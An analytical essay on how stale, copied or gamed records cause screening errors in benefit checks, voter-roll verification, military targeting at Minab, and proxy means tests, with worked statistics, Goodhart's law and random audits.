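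In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt it had raised wholly or partly through averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's banking regulator. Scott Morrison, then prime minister, apologised that June.

### Child Benefit and the missing return journey

A yearly income total doesn't show how much someone earned in a particular fortnight. In 2025, the British tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), used travel records that listed individual journeys but often lacked the journey home.

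HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, who must generally live in the UK to qualify. After a claim for a newborn, it may have no further contact with the parent until the child turns 16, so its record of where a family lives can be many years old. HMRC tried to find parents who had moved abroad by matching its claimants with Home Office travel data. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) gives the fullest account.

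The data came mainly from details that airlines collect before a flight, so they recorded an intention to travel. The UK collects no border data on people leaving, and the systems that the Home Office uses for data sharing held none on people arriving. HMRC's first rollout also covered only flights. A family that never left, or left for a week, could therefore appear to have been abroad for more than 12 weeks:

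- Parents missed or cancelled a flight. GB News' *HMRC warning* describes a mother who was in intensive care with sepsis and another whose child had a seizure at the departure gate.
- A family flew out and came back by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel.
- Residents of Northern Ireland flew out, returned to an airport in the Republic of Ireland, and crossed the land border.
- A travel record belonged to someone else. This might explain the case of Tina Pearson, a childminder who told reporters that she had no passport and had not left the country for three years.

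HMRC knew that the data were imperfect, and its 2024 pilot included a safeguard. The Home Office compared a random sample of 200,000 claimants with a year of flight data. After HMRC had removed a few cases for other reasons, experienced staff checked payroll tax records for evidence that the people in the remaining 4,183 matches still had a job in Britain, and removed 527 of them. HMRC opened enquiries on the other 3,656 and eventually classed 2,245 as ineligible. That is 54% of the 4,183 matches, whereas fraud and error of every kind account for about 2% of Child Benefit spending, so an apparent absence was a good reason to ask a family where it lived.

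Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended each claimant's payments before asking for proof of residence. Experienced staff were not available in time, and HMRC considered the payroll check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them, so it moved the check to the end of the process. It also sent a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions to people who had travelled to countries in the European Economic Area.

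The Home Office searched five years of travel data, whereas the pilot had searched one. HMRC had not planned this and did not notice it until after the rollout had begun, because the proportion of claimants who matched was about the same as before. The longer period increased the risk of investigating parents over an absence that had ended before their child was born.

By 27 July 2026 HMRC had closed about 23,700 of the cases. It had confirmed about 14,400 claimants as eligible and classed 9,300 as ineligible, according to a letter to MPs from its chief executive, Marks (2026). So about 61% of the closed cases involved people entitled to the money. In Northern Ireland the share was 90% (744 of 826). The pilot had probably included only about 140 cases there, and an HMRC official quoted in Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* said this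 may have been too few to reveal the problem.

The 9,300 include people whose payments HMRC ended because they did not reply, and its outcome figures do not separate them from people it found to be living abroad. The number of eligible claimants may also be inexact, because HMRC began to let people confirm their residence by telephone without documents. The National Audit Office thinks this probably lowered the standard of proof. HMRC thinks it explains why a smaller share of cases proved ineligible than in the pilot, although the later payroll check and the longer search period make the two shares hard to compare.

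Early results were also misleading because HMRC could quickly clear people with a British payslip but took longer to find people ineligible. Only 8% of the cases it had closed by December 2025 were ineligible, but by February 2026 the figure was 41%. The travel data therefore looked much less accurate in the first cases to close than they did later.

HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026. It now looks at payroll records first, includes ferry and rail journeys, and leaves out residents of Northern Ireland who travel to the Republic. Claimants have at least a month to respond before HMRC suspends a payment. By late July it had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, finding the claimant ineligible in nearly half of those it closed. HMRC now runs the checks routinely and is considering a longer search period again, with safeguards for absences that predate the claim.

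### Old immigration status on American voter rolls

A person's citizenship can also change without every database recording it. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), a system that government agencies once used mostly to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. In spring 2025, DHS added Social Security data and let states check voter registrations in bulk for free (FactCheck.org, *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters*, 2026).

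The main weakness concerns people born abroad who later became citizens. ProPublica's *Not ready for prime time* (2026), an investigation with The Texas Tribune, found that DHS began using the expanded system while still adding data to it and before it could determine voters' most recent citizenship status. A record that was correct when an immigrant arrived could then count against them after they became a citizen.

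In Boone County, Missouri, the system flagged 74 voters as potential noncitizens. The county clerk, Brianna Lennon, found that a member of her staff had helped the second person on the list register at his naturalisation ceremony. More than half of the 74 turned out to be citizens. In Texas, reporters found at least 87 wrongly flagged voters in 29 counties. DHS had to correct information it had given to at least five states.

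Federal officials have released several counts of the results:

| Count | Registrations checked | People flagged or referred | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | About 35 million | About 4,200 identified as noncitizens | 0.01% |
| January 2026 | 49.5 million | About 10,000 referred to investigators | 0.02% |
| First year of the expanded system | 60 million | About 24,000 potential noncitizens | 0.04% |

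The first row comes from The New Republic's *New DHS Tool to Check Voters’ Citizenship Status Is Already a Mess*, the second from FactCheck.org (citing the New York Times), and the third from the Associated Press's *Trump administration promotes program to check voter eligibility* (2026). The rising share does not necessarily mean SAVE found noncitizens at a growing rate, because officials may refer only some of the people the system flags.

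When only one registration in 2,500 is flagged, a small delay in updating records can account for a large part of the total. If, hypothetically, 3 million of the 60 million registrations belonged to naturalised citizens and SAVE still had the old status for one in 200 of them, 15,000 of the 24,000 flags would be wrong. Boone County's results cannot be generalised to the whole country either. Some of the flags were correct. FactCheck.org reports that officials confirmed noncitizens on the rolls, including people whom county staff had added by mistake and people who had ticked the registration box on a form where they also stated that they were not citizens.

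Using SAVE to check voter rolls made its old errors more serious. Immigrants who apply for a benefit expect to be asked about their status and can supply papers while the application is open, but a voter who registered 20 years ago has no such reason to keep documents at hand. Noncitizens are also far rarer on voter rolls than among immigrants who apply for benefits, so a larger share of SAVE's flags will be wrong.

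According to the Associated Press, some states give flagged voters a month to prove their eligibility, while others suspend their registration immediately. Anthony Nel, who was born in South Africa and had been a U.S. citizen for more than a decade, temporarily lost his Texas voter registration because his passport had expired and he was waiting for a new one.

Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026) reports that in late September 2026 the Supreme Court allowed states to continue using SAVE for the time being. That October, Utah mailed federal-only ballots to more than 4,000 voters who had not answered letters about their citizenship. Many of the voters Utah queried were older people who had not needed documents when they registered. North Carolina wrote to nearly 1,400 flagged voters two days before early voting began. Its elections board confirmed that citizens could still vote while it resolved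 the queries, but Human Rights Watch warned that the letters' vague wording might keep some of them from voting.

Utah's letters have the same weakness as HMRC's. A citizen may fail to reply because they have moved, lost their certificate or mistaken the letter for a scam, and the state then acts on the old record with no new information about their citizenship.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. American databases still listed the site as an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps facility. The missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Military Times gives a toll of at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials.

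Most of the detail about the cause comes from anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The Free Press Journal and Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* publish the same findings and credit them to Bloomberg, so the three articles are one account. By September 2026 the Pentagon had not released its report, although the officials said it had been nearly complete for months. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports, citing CNN, that the military delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike.

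The sequence, as these and other reports give it, runs as follows:

1. The school's land had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which Military Times cites, shows that a wall separated the two at some point between 2013 and 2016. The Los Angeles Times says that the walls and entrances appeared complete by 2017, and that an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.
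2. In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them, but in a system that had no connection to the main target database.
3. Military staff later reviewed the building several times without updating the database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The central database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late.
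4. In late February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that staff used Palantir's Maven Smart System to do in minutes much of the work on target lists that had once taken hours.
5. The Minab site went into Maven with its old classification and came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day.
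6. Some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the attack, expected Maven to warn them about stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site either, after the Pentagon had cut most of those posts.

Reports conflict on what the satellite images could have shown. The Free Press Journal, citing the New York Times, reports that targeting officials relied on imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school. But that would date the imagery to around early 2019, and the school's pitch and painted walls were already visible in 2018. The officials may have had an older or less detailed image, or they may have mistaken signs of a school for part of a military compound because the database listed the site as one. Newer images would have prevented the first mistake but not necessarily the second.

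### "Humans, not AI" and overreliance on Maven

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign attributed the strike to human error, although many people blamed artificial intelligence soon afterwards. These sources said the compound would have been a "deliberate target", which people select in advance from intelligence and satellite images and add to a list that the military maintains for years. On this account, analysts overlooked changes in the imagery and public information about the school, or failed to enter what they found in the database. Albergotti argues that software would have been less likely to make this error, since even an internet search could have revealed the school.

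The officials from the Pentagon's investigation later agreed that the underlying intelligence was out of date, but said that some personnel had relied too much on Maven. Both accounts could be true if people created the wrong entry and their trust in the software then made them less likely to question it.

The stronger claim, that Maven caused the strike, has less support. The site was misclassified before it reached the software, and a slower, paper-based process could have missed the error too. Earlier reviewers had missed it without the pressure of a 1,000-target day. But Maven helped the military prepare far more targets in the time available, which left less attention for each one. To estimate how much that mattered, investigators would need to know how often staff caught similar errors in earlier, slower campaigns.

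Accounts also differ over how much of the target selection Maven did. The Decoder writes that Claude, an Anthropic language model embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti says the model scans and summarises documents and Maven can suggest targets, but language models are a long way from making targeting decisions. A ranking tool can influence which sites the military hits first even if it adds none to the list. If Maven ranked Minab higher because of its supposed naval role, it made someone else's error more consequential.

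Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures measure how well each recognizes things in images, such as the drone footage from Somalia. They don't settle the matter at Minab, where the missiles hit a fixed building that had been on file for years.

Palantir denied responsibility for the data fed into Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and said there was no evidence that its software had failed. Two people familiar with its contracts told the Los Angeles Times that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but that military users often come to expect more from such tools than the contracts promise. Palantir has an obvious interest in the government being held responsible for the data. The officials may also have an interest in blaming the software, since this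 can draw attention away from the people who approved the target.

According to Albergotti, human reviewers usually look over the targets in the last day or two before a strike, and can request a software comparison of old and new satellite images if something looks odd. The software check therefore began only after a person had become suspicious, while some Central Command staff were waiting for the software to alert them to problems. It is not known whether anyone requested a comparison for Minab. The Decoder reports that it is also unclear whether the command used an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

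Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said they had already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the account doesn't include the number of errors caught, errors missed or false alarms.

In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed war crimes at Minab and in a second strike, at Lamerd, which killed 22 people. The mission said the US had not taken every possible step to check whether the school was a military target, and considered this worse than negligence. The finding is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence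 errors cause the Minab school strike*, a White House spokeswoman responded by attacking the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports. The US government had not publicly accepted responsibility.

The mission's reasoning applies regardless of who was right about Maven, because whoever decides on the attack has a duty to verify, whether the outdated entry came from an analyst or a software platform.

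### Missing dates, blocked corrections and copied sources

The organisations could have treated all these records more cautiously if they had let each record's age and origin affect how they used it. Robodebt relied on yearly income totals, which did not show when in the year a person had earned the money. HMRC's matching treated an absence from several years ago as grounds for suspending current payments, and it did not distinguish an unused ticket from a completed journey. At Minab, nothing in the reported process gave an old classification less weight than a recent one.

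A date alone would not have been enough, because someone also has to decide how quickly that type of fact changes. A 50-year-old record of a person's date of birth is still safe to use, but records of a building's use, a job or an address go out of date. The formula for stale entries gives a rough limit on how old these can be. If 2% of buildings change use each year and a military command will accept no more than a 5% chance of a stale entry, it needs to recheck each site about every two and a half years. A 5% chance would be far too high for targets where an error could kill a hundred children.

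Better information already existed in each case, often inside the same government. HMRC had payroll records, Boone County had the voter's registration form, and an American analyst had written a note about the changes in Minab. In Australia, tribunals had rejected the averaging method itself. None of this automatically reached the system producing the errors. Correcting one person's result can hide the need for a wider correction, because the complaint closes while the faulty rule or source remains in use.

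When an agency shares its records, it must also send every later correction to the recipients, as DHS found when it had to contact several states. Until every recipient corrects its copy, an old entry can appear to have support from several sources.

The difference this makes is large. Suppose that a site is equally likely to be civilian or military before anyone checks, and that each source classifies nine sites out of ten correctly. If three independent sources agree that a site is military, the odds that they are right are

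9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1

Among 1,000 such sites, one or two would be civilian. If two of the sources only copied the third, the odds are still 9 to 1, and about 100 of the 1,000 would be civilian. A planner's screen could look the same in both cases.

Robodebt is the clearest example. Its 26 fortnightly incomes agreed perfectly because they all came from one number. The evidence is less direct for Minab. Investigators found that staff had been highly confident that the site was military, and Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, but public accounts do not show how many of those inputs drew on the same old entry. HMRC had nearly the opposite problem, because it suspended payments based on a single source. Its payroll check worked well because employers' tax returns do not depend on airline bookings, but it could not help parents who were self-employed or out of work.

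The same applies to Palantir's new checks. Software that compares entries in the target database with one another can find contradictions, but it will miss an error if every entry for a site is outdated in the same way. Catching that error requires evidence from outside the database, such as a current satellite image, a public map or the school's website.

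## How selection and adaptation weaken a proxy

A record can pick out the wrong cases even when it is current, belongs to the right person and correlates well with the target. An office that selects the most extreme scores also selects the cases where the proxy happened to err in that direction. Once people learn that scores determine who gets paid, they have a reason to change their own. Both effects are easiest to study in poverty programmes, where researchers can compare proxies with household surveys of consumption.

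### Why a good correlation misses half of the poorest

Suppose a government wants to help the poorest 200 of 1,000 households. It cannot measure everyone's consumption, but it has a score whose correlation with consumption, r, is 0.6. Put both on a standard scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For households with a score of p, the expected consumption is then

E[consumption | score = p] = r × p

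A household that scores two standard deviations below average can be expected to consume only 1.2 standard deviations below average. The other 0.8 comes from factors that make the household look poorer than it is. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship, which holds if score and consumption follow a bivariate normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve.

Actual consumption also varies around its expected value, with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), or 0.8. A household at the cut-off for the lowest 20% of scores therefore has only about a one-in-three chance of being in the poorest 20%. Even at a score of −2, the chance is about two in three.

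If the government picks the 200 households with the lowest scores, it reaches 99 of the 200 poorest. The table gives the result for other correlations.

| Correlation between score and consumption | Share of the poorest 20% reached |
|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 20% |
| 0.3 | 33% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 65% |
| 0.9 | 75% |

These counts overstate the harm somewhat, because many of the wrongly chosen households are only just above the line. Average consumption is 0.84 standard deviations below the general average among the 200 selected households, and 1.40 below among the 200 poorest. The programme mostly reaches people who are poorer than average, but it often misses the worst off.

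### Proxy means tests

Many governments choose recipients with a *proxy means test*, which scores households on things that officials can easily observe in place of their income. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2017) give household size and the sex of the household's head as examples. Housing and possessions are other common ones. A typical test works like this:

1. Researchers survey a sample of households, measuring consumption and recording the observable characteristics.
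2. They fit a regression that predicts the logarithm of consumption from those characteristics.
3. Officials collect the same characteristics from every applicant and compute a score.
4. The programme pays households whose scores fall below a line.

Economists describe the mistakes with two rates. The *exclusion error* is the share of the target group that the programme misses. The *inclusion error* is the share of recipients who are outside the target group, which equals one minus precision. In the example above, both are about 50%. They are equal because the programme selects as many households as the target group contains.

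The two rates diverge if the programme pays everyone whose predicted consumption is below the poverty line. Regression predictions vary less than the real values. With r = 0.6, the predictions' standard deviation is 0.6 times that of actual consumption, and few households are therefore predicted to be below the line.

| Rule, for 1,000 households | Selected | Poorest 200 reached | Poorest 200 missed | Others included |
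|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the 200 lowest scores | 200 | 99 | 101 | 101 |
| Take everyone predicted to be below the poverty line | 80 | 50 | 150 | 30 |

The second rule includes few households by mistake but misses three-quarters of the poorest. An official who looked only at the recipients would think the test was working well.

Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2018), in *A poor means test?*, found the same pattern in survey data from nine African countries. Standard tests helped filter out people who weren't poor, but they also excluded many who were. Methods that concentrate on the poor, such as quantile regression, generally did better. Quantile regression estimates a chosen percentile of consumption, such as the 20th, while ordinary regression estimates the average. But no method they considered cut the poverty rate by more than about a quarter, even with a budget that would have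 ended poverty if the government had known everyone's consumption.

A proxy means test also scores whole households. The same economists point out that household data may give little information about each member's living standards, so even a perfectly accurate household score could miss a poor person who lives with better-off relatives.

### Jordan's 57 indicators

Jordan's government launched a cash programme called Takaful in 2019, with financing from the World Bank. Its National Aid Fund first removes applicants who fail basic conditions, such as living below the official poverty line. It then ranks the rest with a formula that estimates their income and wealth from 57 indicators, using data from 37 government agencies as well as a questionnaire. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) argues that this formula misreads hardship, and gives several examples:

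- An old car makes a household less likely to qualify, and a car less than five years old disqualifies it. Mariam, who lives in one of the poorest villages in the south, said her family used its car to carry water and sometimes could not afford the diesel. The programme dropped them in 2022.
- Higher electricity use counts as a sign of wealth. But a 2020 study in Amman found that almost 75% of the low-to-middle-income households it surveyed lived in badly insulated flats, which cost more to heat.
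- Larger families are more likely to qualify, but the formula counts only Jordanian members. It therefore treats a Jordanian woman with a foreign husband and children as a family of one.

The family-size rule is a decision about who counts, and better statistics would not change it. The car and electricity indicators have a different weakness. Richer people do tend to own more cars and use more power, but the formula ranks applicants after the fund has removed many of the better-off, and correlations weaken in a narrower group. In the earlier example, the correlation falls from 0.6 across the whole population to about 0.39 among the poorest 40%. Within that group, a high electricity bill may result from an old refrigerator or a cold flat more often than from a comfortable income.

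The evidence against Takaful consists mainly of interviews. Human Rights Watch conducted 70, including 36 with people or families who had applied. Interviews can show how the formula fails, but not how often. The fund replied that almost no indicator excludes a household by itself, and the World Bank called Takaful one of the most cost-effective poverty programmes in Jordan. The number of rejections doesn't reliably measure the formula's accuracy either. In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places, so even a formula that made no mistakes would have turned away about 70% of them.

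Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to replace the ranking with universal benefits for groups such as children and older people. The consultancy Development Pathways estimated that a modest package would cost 280 million dinars in its first year, less than 1% of national income. Universal benefits avoid errors in estimating poverty, but they also pay families who are not poor. Whether they are better than the ranking depends on the budget and on how many poor families the formula misses. Human Rights Watch asked Jordan to publish its error rates.

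### Phone records in Togo and Afghanistan

The case for proxies is strongest where the alternatives are worse. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the West African country of Togo set up an emergency cash programme called Novissi. The government first ran it around the capital, Lomé, and then wanted to reach the poorest people in the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, or small administrative districts. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) describes the method. People registered with a SIM card, and a random forest, the type of model the NSA used to look for couriers, predicted each person's consumption from their past phone use.

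Emily Aiken and co-authors evaluated the programme in *Nature* in 2022. The phone model reduced exclusion errors by 4% to 21% compared with the geographic options the government was considering, which meant paying people according to where they lived. It increased exclusion errors by 9% to 35% compared with methods that need a full registry of households, though this comparison was hypothetical because Togo had no such registry.

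Both results are relative changes, so if a geographic rule would have missed 50 of every 100 poor people, the phone model would have missed about 40 to 48. That is a useful gain for a government that needs to pay people within weeks, but it still leaves many out. Accuracy varied between regions, and people without a SIM card could not register. A whole family can also share one SIM, or it can pass to another person, as happened with phones in Gaza.

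The results from Afghanistan are similar. Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues (2022), in *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data*, combined phone logs with survey data from an anti-poverty programme for households classed as "ultra-poor", and tested how well each source could identify the eligible ones. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the scores as AU-ROC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing:

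| Information used | AU-ROC |
|---|---|
| Household assets, from a survey | 0.73 |
| Household consumption, from a survey | 0.71 |
| Phone records | 0.68 |

Phone records were almost as good as the survey measures, and combining the two worked better than either alone, but none of the scores was high. Consumption, the usual standard for testing a proxy, scored only 0.71. Being "ultra-poor" under this programme's rules evidently differed from having low recorded consumption, so testing the same phone data against consumption would have produced a different result.

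### How a score ages

After officials score a household, its circumstances change. A 2021 report by Development Pathways, which Human Rights Watch quotes, describes a programme assessing a household in 2015 using a survey from 2010, as if nothing had changed in between.

The loss can be large even if the original survey was good. Suppose a score's correlation with consumption was 0.6 at the time of the survey, and consumption then has a correlation of 0.8 with consumption today. If the old score carries no other information about the present, its correlation with present consumption is

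0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

The share of the poorest 20% that it reaches falls from 50% to 42%. No entry needs to be false for this to happen.

The World Bank recommends "dynamic" registries, which update themselves from other government databases. These can record a new job or a newly registered car much sooner than a survey repeated every few years. But they can only update the information those databases contain. A vehicle register, for example, shows that a family has a car but not whether the family can afford fuel.

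A model based on phone logs can go out of date even when the logs are recent, because its weights come from a survey taken at one time. If an operator later cut the price of calls in some districts, people there would call more, and the old model might score them as richer than they are. The government would have to survey consumption again to notice the error.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

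In the examples so far, nobody has reacted to the score. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes what happens when people start using a measure to control something. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Here "target" means a number that somebody is trying to raise or lower. In the terms used for screening systems, that number is the proxy, and its link with the real target weakens when people try to change it.

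Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen. Each has a counterpart in screening:

- Regressional Goodhart is the effect behind the first example. If a proxy equals the target plus noise, choosing extreme values of the proxy also means choosing extreme values of the noise.
- Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a range where the usual relationship no longer holds. A survey might show that people who make fewer calls are poorer. But the phones with hardly any calls could include spare SIM cards belonging to traders, whom the model would rank among the poorest.
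- Causal Goodhart occurs when the decision-maker's own action breaks the link. Jordan's formula gives priority to families in tents and tin structures. If a ministry moved those families into flats, the formula would rank them as less poor even if their incomes stayed the same.
- Adversarial Goodhart occurs when other people act on the proxy for their own purposes. A family might register its car in a cousin's name, or a mayor might lower the poverty scores of likely supporters.

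The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the first variant does not seem to be what the original law was about, and that any definition wide enough to include it becomes very broad. The objection is fair, because choosing the lowest 20% of scores leaves the correlation in the population at 0.6. The distinction also matters in practice. An office can estimate regressional losses from a survey before the programme starts, but adversarial losses appear only after people know that the score matters.

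There is some disagreement over whether regressional losses can be corrected. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to overcome, because Bayesian statistics can allow for the noise. Manheim and Garrabrant say that it cannot be avoided. Both are right, the first about estimating consumption and the second about selecting households. A statistician can correct the estimate of each household's consumption by multiplying every score by r. But this leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so the programme would still pay the same 200 households and miss the same 101. Only a more informative proxy would change who is selected.

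### Colombian scores below the line

The clearest evidence of adversarial change comes from Colombia, where the government introduced a proxy means test in the 1990s. The test, called SISBEN, scored each family from 0 (poorest) to 100 (least poor). Urban families scoring 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. The national government supplied the questionnaire and software, but each municipality ran its own interviews and processed the answers.

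Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined records for about 18 million people in towns and cities between 1994 and 2003. Without manipulation, the scores should form a smooth curve, with about as many families just above the eligibility line of 47 as just below it. Up to 1998, they found no clear break. Some time after July 1997, the government gave municipal officials the formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998 onwards, the curve dropped sharply at exactly 47, and the drop grew over the years.

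The researchers then recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. Most of them matched, so in most places nobody had simply typed in a lower final score. Someone must have changed the answers or invented them. Looking for families in the same municipality and month whose answers were almost identical, the researchers identified about 415,000 people with highly suspicious records:

- 97% of them had scores below 47, compared with 50% of people in a nationally representative survey from 1993.
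- 91% of them had their interview after 1997.
- One municipality recorded about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions.

The people in that last group also had the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk, which points to organised manipulation by officials. Individual families may have cheated too. There were stories of people hiding possessions and of families borrowing and lending children to change their household size.

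Camacho and Conover checked several explanations other than manipulation. A change in the economy should also have appeared in ordinary household surveys, where nobody could gain from a low score, but scores calculated from the 1993, 1997 and 2003 surveys showed no break at 47. The number of interviews in poorer and richer neighbourhoods stayed fairly constant, so officials had not become much better at finding poor people.

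Their explanation is political. In their model, a mayor who wants to help their party win the next election lowers the scores of a share p of the people above the line:

p = ψφRb[1 − F(s₀)] / c

R is what winning is worth to the politician, b is what a voter gains from a lower score, and F(s₀) is the share of people who already qualify. ψ is the degree of political competition, φ is larger when more voters are close to undecided, and c reflects the cost of cheating. Giving officials the formula reduced c, because they could now work out which answers would produce a qualifying score. Consistent with the model's prediction about competition, the break at the line was about 0.18 standard deviations larger when a municipality's previous mayoral election had been closer by one standard deviation.

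The timing is strong evidence that knowledge of the formula mattered, but people's understanding of how to qualify also changed. In the early years, many Colombians thought an interview alone was enough, and municipalities carried out more interviews around elections. People gradually learned that they needed a low score. Demand for altered scores may therefore have risen at about the same time as officials learned how to alter them, and comparing dates cannot separate the two effects.

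More than 14,000 families in eight municipalities had false records with a score of zero, the bottom of the scale, which real answers could not produce. A programme that served the "poorest" first would have put these families at the top of its list. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove more generally that whether stricter selection helps depends on how often the gap between proxy and goal is very large. With the bell-curve errors of the first example, a stricter cut-off still finds poorer households on average. If very large gaps are common enough, they dominate the extreme scores, and further selection becomes useless for the goal (El-Mhamdi and Hoang's "weak law") or harmful to it (their "strong law").

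Colombia's planning department has since added a prediction of "income-generating capacity" to the formula and begun checking people's answers against 34 public and private databases, according to Karisma, a Colombian digital-rights organisation. Outside records make it harder to invent answers, but they also bring in their own errors. Income-generating capacity is also further from present need, since a qualified worker who has just lost a job may have a high capacity to earn but no money for food.

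### Should the formula be secret?

Jordan's National Aid Fund refused to give Human Rights Watch the full list of indicators or their weights, saying they were for internal use and "constantly changing." Colombia's experience provides some support for this secrecy. If families knew exactly how much a car or a refrigerator counted against them, more of them might hide one and take places from poorer families who answered honestly.

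But the Colombian officials who learned the formula got it from the government as part of their job, so keeping it from the public would not have stopped them. Openness also helped to expose the manipulation, since Camacho and Conover needed both the formula and the records to show that the scores matched the recorded answers and that those answers were suspect. They also found suggestive evidence of less cheating at the eligibility cutoff in municipalities with more community organisations and higher newspaper circulation.

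Secrecy also doesn't keep applicants from adapting. Takaful's online form rejects applications in which living expenses exceed income by more than a set margin, which the fund puts at about 20%. The fund introduced this limit because many applicants had reported high expenses and no income. Abdelhameed, who works in a coffee shop in Amman, earned 250 dinars a month. His rent was 140, and his bills and other expenses came to 320. He found that he could apply only by lowering his stated expenses to match his income. The limit was meant to catch false answers, but it led him to give one, so his file didn't show the debts and family help that made his situation precarious.

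Other people may change how they live to fit what they believe the formula rewards. A family that suspects its old car counts against it might sell it and be left with no way to fetch water or get to work. A secret formula makes such mistakes more likely, because people act on rumours about indicators that may carry little weight.

The risk of publishing an indicator depends on how easily someone can fake it. Self-reported income is easy to change and hard to check, so publishing its exact weight would help people cheat. An electricity reading comes from the utility company, and a family can lower it only by using less power. Publishing some rules creates almost no opportunity for fraud. Jordan's formula leaves out foreign husbands and children, and applicants cannot change that, but a woman needs to know the rule to challenge the family size on her file.

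## Testing a system against the true target

Colombia's altered scores left a visible break at the eligibility line, but most gaps between a proxy and its target don't show up in an office's own records. To find them, the office needs another source of information about the target, ideally a full investigation of randomly selected cases. Weaker methods can still help if such an investigation costs too much or if nobody can observe the target.

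### Random audits

A *random audit* is a full check of cases drawn by chance, whether or not the system flagged them. An office that checks only flagged cases can learn the system's precision but not how much it misses. In the benefit office with 1,000 claims, checking all 100 flagged claims would reveal 30 frauds, but the office would not know whether the other 900 contained 20 frauds or 200. It therefore could not work out the system's detection rate or tell whether the system did better than chance.

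Suppose the office also investigates 200 of the 900 unflagged claims, drawn at random, and finds 4 frauds. Each of the 200 stands for 4.5 claims, so the estimated number of missed frauds is

4 × 4.5 = 18

The estimate of 20 missed frauds is rough. Finding 4 frauds in 200 claims is compatible with about 7 to 45 missed frauds, which puts the detection rate between 40% and 81%. A larger sample would narrow the range. Offices can also draw a *stratified* sample, taking more cases from groups where they expect more errors and then weighting the results to represent the whole population.

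For very rare targets, even a large audit may find nothing. If the NSA had fully investigated 1,000 random phones in Pakistan without finding a courier, it could have concluded only that couriers used fewer than about 0.3% of phones. That would still allow for about 165,000 courier phones among the 55 million.

A random audit also relies on a full check uncovering the truth. An auditor may miss cash income that left no record, and still has to judge whether a false statement was deliberate.

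### The American tax authority's random audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, audits both targeted and randomly sampled tax returns. Its operational audits target returns it has some reason to choose, and for tax year 2014 they covered 780,627 of about 148 million returns, or 0.53%. Its National Research Program takes a stratified random sample of about 13,500 to 15,500 returns a year, and examiners check each one almost line by line.

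*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. They then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways, by weighting each return by that probability and by measuring how steeply the audit rate rose with it. The true gap lies between the two results if certain conditions hold. The researchers checked those conditions using about 2.5 million tax records matched to voter files in North Carolina, where many voters state their race.

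"Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits" reports that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers on low and middle incomes, and the IRS audits EITC claimants more than most taxpayers. But much of the gap arose among the claimants themselves, where the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others.

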